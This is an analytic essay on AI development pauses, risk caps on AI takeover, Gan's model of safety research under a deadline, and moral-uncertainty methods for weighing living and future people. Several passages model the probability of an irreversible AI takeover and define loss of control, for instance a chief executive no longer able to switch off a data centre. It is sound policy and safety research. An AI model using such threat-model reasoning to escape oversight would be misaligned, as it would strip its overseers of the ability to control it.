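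They expect this compromise to lower existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy, because governments would adopt the best measures first and later ones partly duplicate them. For example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen spreads widely and a 10 percent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of spread, and better monitoring would halve the chance that spread leads to catastrophe. Whichever measure a government adopts first lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, and the other then lowers it by only a quarter of a point.

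### One programme and three groups of people

Suppose an AI safety programme costs the United States $100 billion, does not delay AI, and lowers the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. Suppose also that each life is worth $7 million, without discounting. Counting only living Americans, the programme saves 33,000 lives in expectation, worth $231 billion. Counting all eight billion people now alive, it saves 800,000, worth $5.6 trillion. If extinction would also prevent 100 future generations of the same size, the benefit is about $566 trillion. The programme is worthwhile in all three cases.

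Now suppose the government can buy more programmes at the same price, each of which lowers the risk half as much as the one before.

| What counts | Programmes worth buying | Total cost | Total cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living Americans | 2 | $200 billion | 0.0150 points |
| All living people | 6 | $600 billion | 0.0197 points |
| Living people and 100 future generations | 13 | $1,300 billion | 0.0200 points |
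| The probability of extinction alone | All of them | No limit | Approaches 0.02 points |

A government that cares only about its living citizens achieves three-quarters of the possible reduction in risk while spending less than a sixth as much as the government that counts future generations. This fits Shulman and Thornley's claim, but the result depends on how fast the returns fall. If each programme removed only a tenth less risk than the one before, the first government would buy eight programmes and achieve 57 percent of the possible reduction. The second would buy 83 programmes for $8.3 trillion and achieve nearly all of it. Shulman and Thornley give reasons to expect returns to fall steeply, but they give no measurements.

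The governments agree on the first programme because a lower risk of extinction benefits both living and future people, and the programme costs little compared with either benefit. Counting more people only increases the benefit. A pause, however, reduces living people's chance of a much longer life. In the running example, even the first month of waiting shortens their expected lives, while a civilisation that could last a billion years gains from all five years. Those who speak for the living and for the future therefore disagree about whether to pause at all. If the initial risk is higher or falls faster, they can agree to begin a pause but may want to end it decades apart.

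Safety spending can cause the same conflict if it slows AI down. In Gan's model, a company can take computing power for safety research either from its customers or from the research that makes its AI more capable, and the second choice delays every later advance. People who hope that AI will cure their illnesses could then lose more from the delay than they gain in safety.

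## A cap on monthly risk combined with a limit on delay

A government can cap the risk of catastrophe instead of minimising it or trading it against other goods. It rejects every policy that would exceed the cap and chooses among the rest on other grounds, such as cost. Since a cap alone would allow an endless pause, the government can also limit how late AI may arrive. Whoever chooses the two limits still has to decide how much risk is worth accepting, even though the limits seem to remove the need to put a value on human survival.

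### Proposals to gain a year or two

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for American regulation:

- Pause improvements to the most capable models for a time, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
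- Set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish.
- Allow companies to use AI in their own AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- Cap the risk that each company may create, as estimated by independent assessors. The example is less than 1 percent existential risk per month.

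The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers the cap the best option if a government can carry it out well, because the speed of progress is an imperfect proxy for risk. Under a cap, a company could keep advancing when it had strong evidence of safety. It would also have a reason to choose safer but less efficient algorithms, or to withdraw a model it had caught misbehaving.

The 1 percent comes from an illustrative example. In it, companies moving at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent. Regulation could cut that to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over 18 months and three companies, a 40 percent risk averages about 1 percent per company per month. If regulation stretched the period to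 30 months, the same total risk would average only about 0.6 percent. The group adds that the cap should be higher than the average, since the later months are probably more dangerous.

The group calls this threshold "enormously high". The US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1 percent monthly risk, spread over the roughly 730 hours in a month, is about 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be far worse.

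The limit on delay comes from competition with China. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress relies on American models and algorithms.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly argues that delaying critical capabilities by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. According to The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants the time used to test models and understand what happens inside them, and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United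 States and its allies.

### What an extra year would achieve

The value of an extra year depends on how much safety research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a government could promise both a cap and a deadline despite this uncertainty. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, developing more capable models and safety research. The monthly hazard is

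(hazard from the current model + hazard from advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S),

where S is the company's stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2 to S halves the hazard. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the probability of catastrophe (here an irreversible loss of human control) depends on the cumulative hazard H and equals 1 − e^(−H). The 75 percent risk at full speed corresponds to an H of 1.386.

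Gan takes the scenario's main inputs from the AI Futures Project's example and stresses that they are judgments, not estimates. To quantify the productivity of safety research, Gan assumes that the fall from 75 to 40 percent would result from a one-year pause at the start, with the usual 5 percent of computing power going to safety research. This implies that each month of that research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

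The same formula applies to Amodei's extra year or two. If the risk starts at 75 percent and safety research is as productive as assumed, one extra year lowers the risk to 40 percent and two lower it to 18 percent. If the research is half as productive, the risk falls to 57 percent with one extra year and 41 percent with two. If the research achieves nothing, waiting raises the risk slightly, to about 76 percent, because existing models stay dangerous in the meantime.

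Rules about computing power fix the pace of development but leave the risk uncertain. Gan sets each rule to delay AI by about a year. If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and the ban on using recent models for AI research raises it by 16.8 points, because the company spends longer operating dangerous models. If a cap fixes the monthly risk instead, the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's simulation, the delay grows from 12 months to 25 if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and to 52 if it is a quarter as productive.

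### When no rule can keep both promises

Gan sets the cap so that obeying it delays development by exactly one year, the most that competition allows. The resulting cap is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. At full speed, development would exceed the cap from month 13 onwards, and three-quarters of the total hazard would fall in the last three months.

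Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month from use alone. At that rate, catastrophe would come after 11 days on average. That hazard is 57 times the cap, so safety knowledge has to halve it about 5.8 times.

A company that puts all its computing power into safety research uses 20 times the usual share, but Gan assumes that diminishing returns let it learn only 2.74 times as fast. Each halving then takes 2.9 months, and the company needs at least 17.2 months to get the final model under the cap. It has 30 months, which is the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay.

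If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the minimum would double to 34.4 months, past the 30-month deadline. The minimum equals the deadline when productivity is 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed value. Below that, no rule can meet both the risk cap and the deadline. Changing when the company pauses, or slowing down gradually, cannot help because the calculation already assumes that the company learns at the fastest possible rate for all 30 months.

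### Learning first and then replaying development

A value above 0.57 does not guarantee success, because a company that only does safety research never develops the final model. Gan shows that a simple plan works at 0.69 and above. For the first year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research, and its models do not improve. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly one year late.

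The plan relies on the growth of computing power, which doubles every six months in the scenario. After a year the company has four times as much, so it can repeat the original development work with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the other seven-eighths for safety research.

The plan needs productivity above 0.57 mainly because advancing to the final model adds as much hazard as operating it, so the company must halve the hazard once more. Gan's results don't settle whether any rule could meet both the risk cap and the delay limit when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

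At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Customers receive no AI services until month 30, so they lose the entire value of the first two years. They lose only 13 percent of the value of the first five years, because services improve and expand so quickly that most of their value comes later.

If the government can rule out any productivity below the assumed one, Gan finds a plan under which customers lose less. The company does only safety research for 7.5 months, then divides its computing power between development (21 percent), safety (40 percent) and customers (39 percent). Customers lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value and about half of the two-year value, and the remaining risk is again 8 percent. The plan with the larger loss to customers would leave a risk of only 2 percent at this higher productivity.

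All these figures depend on Gan's interpretation of the 40 percent. If reaching 40 percent took a year with all computing power on safety research, rather than 5 percent of it, safety research would be much less productive than Gan assumes. With the cap and the full-speed risk unchanged, the company would need about 36 months to get the final model under the cap, so it could not keep both promises under any rule.

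The plan also assumes that lessons from weak models fully protect stronger ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as models improve, the plan needs higher productivity than assumed. If development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, the share of five-year services lost under the plan rises from 13 to 43 percent.

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when more capable models can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, an early one-year pause is best. But if safety research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is after about nine months. Waiting until then lowers the remaining risk only from 30 to 27 percent, and a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the cap.

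### What the lower risk is worth

Gan reports risk and services separately, without converting one into the other. The P × K rule can convert between them because Gan calculates the lost services as if no catastrophe happened, so the loss can count as a fall in K. Suppose for now that K includes only five years of services.

At a full-speed risk of 75 percent, the cheaper plan raises the chance of survival from 0.25 to 0.92. It is worthwhile even if it greatly reduces K, as long as K falls by less than 73 percent (1 − 0.25/0.92). At a full-speed risk of 5 percent, removing the risk entirely would justify losing at most 5 percent of K.

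The lower figures deserve attention because Gan cites a forecasting group's estimate of 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100, and both Gan and Jones cite survey medians of 5 to 10 percent. The table uses Gan's main productivity figure and assumes that each plan removes the same proportion of the cumulative hazard at every level of risk.

| Risk at full speed | Largest loss of K the cheaper plan justifies | Is a 4.1% loss worthwhile? | Largest loss of K the costlier plan justifies | Is a 13% loss worthwhile? |
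|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 73% | Yes | 74% | Yes |
| 25% | 24% | Yes | 25% | Yes |
| 10% | 9.4% | Yes | 9.9% | No |
| 5% | 4.7% | Barely | 4.9% | No |

Gan's cap does not account for this difference, because it is set to use up the year of permitted delay. If the full-speed risk is lower, the cap is proportionally lower too, so a society facing a 5 percent risk would wait as long and lose as many services as one facing 75 percent. If the cap stayed at 0.0492 instead, it would not slow development at all in the 5 percent case, because the hazard would peak at about 0.044 a month even at full speed. Yet the plan that loses fewer services would still be barely worthwhile.

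### Why five years of services are not K

The percentage of services lost depends heavily on the period the modeller chooses. The plan that loses more services loses none after month 30. Its loss is 100 percent of the value over two years and 13 percent over five. Over ten years it would be about 3 percent, even if services stopped growing after the fifth year. The plan would never be worthwhile if K covered only two years, but over ten years it would be worthwhile even at a full-speed risk of 5 percent.

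The period also affects the choice between the plans. At the assumed productivity and a full-speed risk of 75 percent, the plan that gives up fewer services has the higher expected value if only five-year services matter (0.92 × 0.959 = 0.88, against 0.98 × 0.87 = 0.85). If those services make up less than about two-thirds of K, the other plan is better because it leaves less risk.

Services also don't include the much longer lives that advanced AI might bring. If people now alive can expect the 1,400 extra years of the running example, a one-year delay at the present death rate would lose them about 0.7 percent of that. A plan that cuts a 5 percent risk to almost nothing is then clearly worth the delay. For a civilisation that lasts a billion years, the delay loses only a billionth of K.

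The loss of K could also be larger than the loss of services, for example if a rival took the lead and used it to impose a worse future. Gan leaves the rival out of the model and relies on the deadline to prevent this. The choice of a one-year limit on delay therefore also depends on a judgment about how bad it would be to fall behind.

### What the cap leaves open

Enforcing both limits rules out an endless pause and, where the cap binds, a race at full speed, but it does not guarantee a low total risk. If the hazard stayed at Gan's cap for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. The plans have a much lower probability of catastrophe because their hazard is far below the cap most of the time.

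A constant monthly cap would have to be about 0.09 percent per company to guarantee that the total risk does not exceed 8 percent. In Gan's model, safety research alone would then take a company at least 29 of the 30 months, even at the assumed productivity. Gan suggests limiting the cumulative hazard instead, which would limit the total risk directly and let a company use most of its allowance in the dangerous final months.

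Someone also has to choose the level of the cap. The AI Futures Project suggests setting it at the level of risk that the United States could achieve alone. The government would tighten the cap if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China accelerated. This method bases the cap on what is achievable and leaves open whether AI is worth the remaining risk. If a lasting worldwide ban were possible, accepting a 40 percent risk would be better only if a future with safe AI were at least 67 percent more valuable than one without AI.

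Politicians and companies already disagree about that choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. The news site Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that his proposals for legislation include safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop its successors. That wait is much shorter than the AI Futures Project's nine months. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a law to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

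Measuring the risk may be harder than agreeing on a cap. The AI Futures Project would give several independent assessors the same access as employees, ask each to estimate the risk over a specific future period, and take a weighted average. This would first require a definition of takeover. Defining it as a billion deaths, for example, is clear, but governments might have lost the power to intervene long before then. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's data centre, is more useful but vaguer. Existing assessments offer little guidance. The group notes that a recent report by the evaluation organisation METR contains no numerical estimate of risk.

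A year without catastrophe would be weak evidence that the assessors were right to judge the companies within a 1 percent monthly cap. With three companies, the chance of such a year would be 70 percent if each carried a 1 percent risk a month, and 48 percent if each carried 2 percent.

Companies would benefit from low risk estimates. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports independent audits of companies' risk reports but asks who would decide whether a report is good enough. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game. The AI Futures Project worries that a government could use biased assessments to punish a company it dislikes, since nobody could prove the bias. The group recommends starting with simpler rules and working towards a cap, because auditors can check shares of computing power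 more objectively than risk.

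## Choosing a policy when the right objective is uncertain

A modeller can be unsure whose lives should count. In the running example, a five-year pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 8 percent. At the present death rate, people now alive lose an average of 16 years of life each, but a civilisation that could last a billion years gains an expected 20 million. The pause is therefore worse on the person-affecting view but better on the impersonal one. A modeller with some credence (degree of belief) in both views needs a way to combine these judgements.

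The simplest way to choose a policy is to follow the more plausible view and ignore the other. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that the result depends on how one counts views. Someone with 10 percent credence in egoism and 90 percent in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten versions of it, would have to act as an egoist, because each version gets only 9 percent. This method also ignores how much better or worse a policy is on each view.

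### Averaging value across views

A second method follows *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) in treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each policy, the modeller multiplies its value on each moral view by the credence in that view and adds the results, then picks the policy with the highest total.

Suppose a year of life is worth the same on both views and eight billion people are alive at any time. On the person-affecting view, the pause loses 16 × 8 billion, or 128 billion, years of life. On the impersonal view, it gains 20 million × 8 billion years, 1.25 million times the loss. If humanity also settled 800 planets like Earth, the gain would be a billion times the loss. With 1 percent credence in the impersonal view, the expected gain would be about ten million times the expected loss. The pause would be the better choice at any credence above one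 in a billion.

Greaves and Ord (2017) show in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* that this happens across many theories of population ethics. They compare the Total View, which adds up everyone's well-being, with theories that count average well-being, give less value to each additional person or count only existing people. On the Total View, the value of preventing extinction grows without limit as the number of possible future people grows. On the other theories, any advantage of taking the risk stays below a fixed limit. So for any credence in the Total View above zero, the average favours safety if the number of possible future people is large enough.

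In their numerical example, people give up 0.1 percent of their lifetime well-being to make imminent extinction less likely by one chance in 100,000. If humanity avoids imminent extinction, it lasts a million years, with seven billion people per century. The sacrifice saves 700 million future lives in expectation, and the well-being given up is equivalent to seven million present lives. The net gain on the Total View is therefore 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view. The sacrifice is the better choice if one's credence in the Total View is more than about 1 percent of one's credence in the person-affecting view.

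The result has an important exception. On "critical-level" theories, an extra life improves the world only if its well-being is above some threshold. If the threshold is high, a huge population of mediocre lives counts as a huge loss, so with enough credence in such a theory, the credence-weighted average across theories could favour extinction. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows that average utilitarianism fits the same pattern, because it gives nearly the same verdicts as a critical-level theory when a large enough population exists whatever we do.

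### The charge of fanaticism

Critics call averaging *fanatical* because a view that hardly anyone believes can determine the choice if its stakes are high enough. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any insect is as bad as killing a human. Someone who averaged might have to organise their whole life around insects even if they were almost certain that the theory was false.

Greaves and Ord accept that extreme cases are a problem. In "Pascal's mugging", an unarmed stranger promises any benefit you like in return for your wallet. Expected value seems to favour handing it over, since a large enough promised benefit outweighs any doubt. But people also sensibly insure their homes against fires that have well under a 1 percent chance of happening. Greaves and Ord think extinction risk is more like insurance, because an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1 percent credence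 in the Total View or a critical-level theory. They still consider it reasonable to reject averaging because of their results.

The pause resembles insurance as long as credence in the impersonal view is around 1 percent and the pause cuts risk by two percentage points. Even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion-year future, the expected gain on a single planet would be 1,250 times the loss. The comparison fails for someone whose credence in that view is one in a million.

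Limiting the total value a future can have would also prevent fanaticism. As Forethought notes, a sufficiently small chance of any outcome, however good, would then not justify a given sacrifice. But the modeller would have to choose the limit, and a high limit would leave the impersonal view dominant.

### Giving each view the same scale

The calculation above assumed that a year of life has the same value on both views. A modeller who wants to give the views equal influence can instead rescale them so that the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1 on each view.

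If immediate extinction scores 0 and a successful launch today, which gives 1,400 years per person or a billion years of civilisation, scores 1, the pause loses 16 of 1,400 years per person, or 0.011, on the person-affecting view and gains 0.020 on the impersonal one. The pause has the higher average score if the credence in the impersonal view is above 36 percent. With the higher mortality of 1/40 a year, the pause loses 119 years per person and the threshold rises to 81 percent.

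The threshold also depends on which outcomes set the ends of the scale. If the modeller uses only the two available policies, the better policy under each view scores 1 and the other scores 0, so pausing is best only when credence in the view that favours it is above 50 percent. Suppose the modeller adds a third policy, "never build", which gives people 40 years each and, if nothing but AI threatens humanity, guarantees a billion years of civilisation. Pausing is then best when that credence is between 6 and 55 percent. At 20 percent, adding "never build" changes the best policy from continuing to pausing, even though never building is the worst of the three.

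Newberry and Ord report that research on such methods favours equalising the variance of the scores (a measure of their spread) rather than their range. With two policies, this gives the same 50 percent threshold. Greaves and Ord conclude that when theories have equal influence, "all bets are off" about whether the Total View prevails in realistic cases.

### A moral parliament

A different approach is to imagine the views bargaining in a parliament, where each has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. Bostrom (2009) called the idea a kind of metaphor and somewhat under-determined. In a reply to critics of his paper on when to launch superintelligence, he suggested that the person-affecting view could be one caucus in such a parliament.

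Newberry and Ord propose a voting rule under which the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to offer concessions, since it would otherwise risk losing. The parliament actually adopts the option with the most votes, but the delegates don't know this.

Suppose the delegates can also choose a short late pause, in which developers finish the system and then test it for two years before launch. Bostrom's timing results suggest that such a pause can benefit people now alive if research on the finished system is fast. Assume that the pause cuts the risk from 10 to 8.8 percent.

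| Policy | Life-years per person now alive | Expected years of civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1,260 | 900 million |
| Two-year late pause | 1,259.5 | 912 million |
| Five-year pause | 1,244 | 920 million |

With 30 percent credence in the impersonal view, a failed negotiation would mean a 30 percent chance of the five-year pause and a 70 percent chance of continuing. That lottery is worth about 1,255 years per person and 906 million years of civilisation. Both caucuses do better with the late pause, so they should agree to it. The same holds at any credence between about 3 and 60 percent. The person-affecting delegates would prefer the lottery below that range, and the impersonal delegates would prefer it above.

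At a credence of 1 percent, the impersonal delegates could therefore get only a smaller concession, whereas averaging life-years would give them the full five-year pause. Newberry and Ord also argue that averaging tends to choose extreme options and miss compromises. Averaging in life-years does so here, but averaging on the scales from 0 to 1 also selects the late pause, at credences between about 3 and 58 percent, because this compromise achieves 60 percent of the possible gain on the impersonal view and leaves people now alive almost no worse off.

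The parliament's choice can depend on which pairs of options come to a vote. With three views and three options, for example, two-thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C and two-thirds C to A. Delegates who vote on one issue at a time also can't give way on a minor issue to win a major one, so they may choose a set of policies that is worse than another set according to every view. A single negotiation over all future decisions would solve this second problem, but nobody could work out its result.

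Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, considers a version of bargaining in which each view gets a share of the decision-maker's resources. This suits a safety budget, which a government can divide among projects, better than a pause, which sets one launch date for everyone. Plant also reports that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, tentatively judged bargaining inferior to the leading alternative.

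### Risk aversion and futures worse than extinction

People who dislike gambling with humanity's future may want to minimise the probability of catastrophe for that reason alone. The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* formalises this aversion by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. One version replaces the probability p of doing at least as well as a given outcome with p^k, where k above 1 means risk aversion. k changes the weights of outcomes, whereas the risk aversion coefficient γ changes their values. Someone with k = 1.5 values an even chance of 100 units or nothing at about 35 units, rather than 50.

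If catastrophe is worth zero and all survivors get K, the value of a policy becomes P^k × K, and the P × K rule becomes

(P_a / P_b)^k > K_b / K_a.

The largest loss of K that the five-year pause can justify rises from 2.2 percent to 3.2 percent when k is 1.5 and to about 20 percent when k is 10. Extreme risk aversion thus brings the objective closer to minimising the probability of catastrophe.

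This depends on catastrophe being the worst outcome. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, adds a future in which most people suffer for a billion years. He measures value in years of extraordinarily happy life. The last column follows from his formula with k = 1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
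| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Under ordinary expected value, the happy future has a hundred times the weight of the miserable one. Lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, with the other probabilities rising in proportion, gains about a billion units. With k = 1.5, the miserable future has almost five times the weight of the happy one. The same change then lowers the score, so hastening extinction scores higher than preventing it.

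Pettigrew adds that even people who don't mind risk may have to choose this way. He thinks a leader roped to other climbers should turn back if a few of them would refuse the danger, so decisions for others should give extra weight to the cautious. He does not claim that anyone should work towards extinction, and says he does not know whether to accept the conclusion or reject one of the assumptions behind it.

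The conclusion holds across a wide range of probabilities of extinction, but it is sensitive to other numbers. Pettigrew finds that with k = 1.5 it fails if the happy future is more than about 2.5 times as good as he assumes, for example because art and science have value beyond the pleasure they give. It also fails if the probability of the miserable future is below about 1 in 24 million, rather than the 1 in 10 million he assumes, and nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of two or three.

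Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, dispute the argument at several points. They explain the climbing case by a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent, which doesn't require adopting anyone's attitude to risk. They also point out that policies affect who will be born and how cautious those people will be. A parent might be able to choose between having a cautious child with uncertain prospects now and a daring child with secure ones later. If the parent adopts the attitude of the child who will exist, then whichever option they choose, the other would have been right.

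Their most practical reply is that someone who fears a miserable future should try to prevent it directly, for example by reducing the danger of permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, a given reduction in that danger is better if it makes good futures more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. Voluntary extinction is also unrealistic, and violent routes to extinction, such as war, could make a miserable future more likely. These replies undermine the case for hastening extinction, but they do not show that risk aversion supports minimising the probability of catastrophe. A risk-averse modeller still has to include futures worse than extinction and ask how each policy changes their probability.

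### Reporting several value nodes side by side

A modeller can also show the results under each view separately. The table adds the late pause to the earlier results for the running example. The discounted rows count only value after launch.

| Value node | Continue | Two-year late pause | Five-year pause | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of survival | 90% | 91.2% | 92% | Five-year pause |
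| Life-years per person now alive | 1,260 | 1,259.5 | 1,244 | Continue |
| Billion-year future, no discounting | 900 million | 912 million | 920 million | Five-year pause |
| Billion-year future, discounted at 0.5% a year | 180.0 | 180.6 | 179.5 | Late pause |
| Billion-year future, discounted at 2% a year | 45.0 | 43.8 | 41.6 | Continue |

The late pause comes first or second in every row, which we could not see from a model with a single value node. Someone who cares only about people now alive has little reason to oppose the late pause but substantial reason to oppose the five-year one, so moral disagreement matters more for the five-year pause. We could drop a policy that came last in every row without settling any moral question.

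The number of rows that favour a policy is not a good guide, because the modeller could make continuing look better by adding three more discount rates. The late pause falls 2.6 percent short of the best policy at a 2 percent discount rate, while continuing falls no more than 2.2 percent short in any row. Whether this favours continuing depends on how much credence the 2 percent rate deserves.

The modeller can help by reporting the credence at which the choice changes. For the choice between continuing and the five-year pause, this credence is about one in a million if a year of life counts equally on both views, and 36 percent if each view has its own scale from 0 to 1. The decision-maker therefore has to choose the scale as well as the credence. In a government, people may each be certain of different views. Greaves and Ord note that averaging could be applied to that disagreement too,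 but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each person's view.
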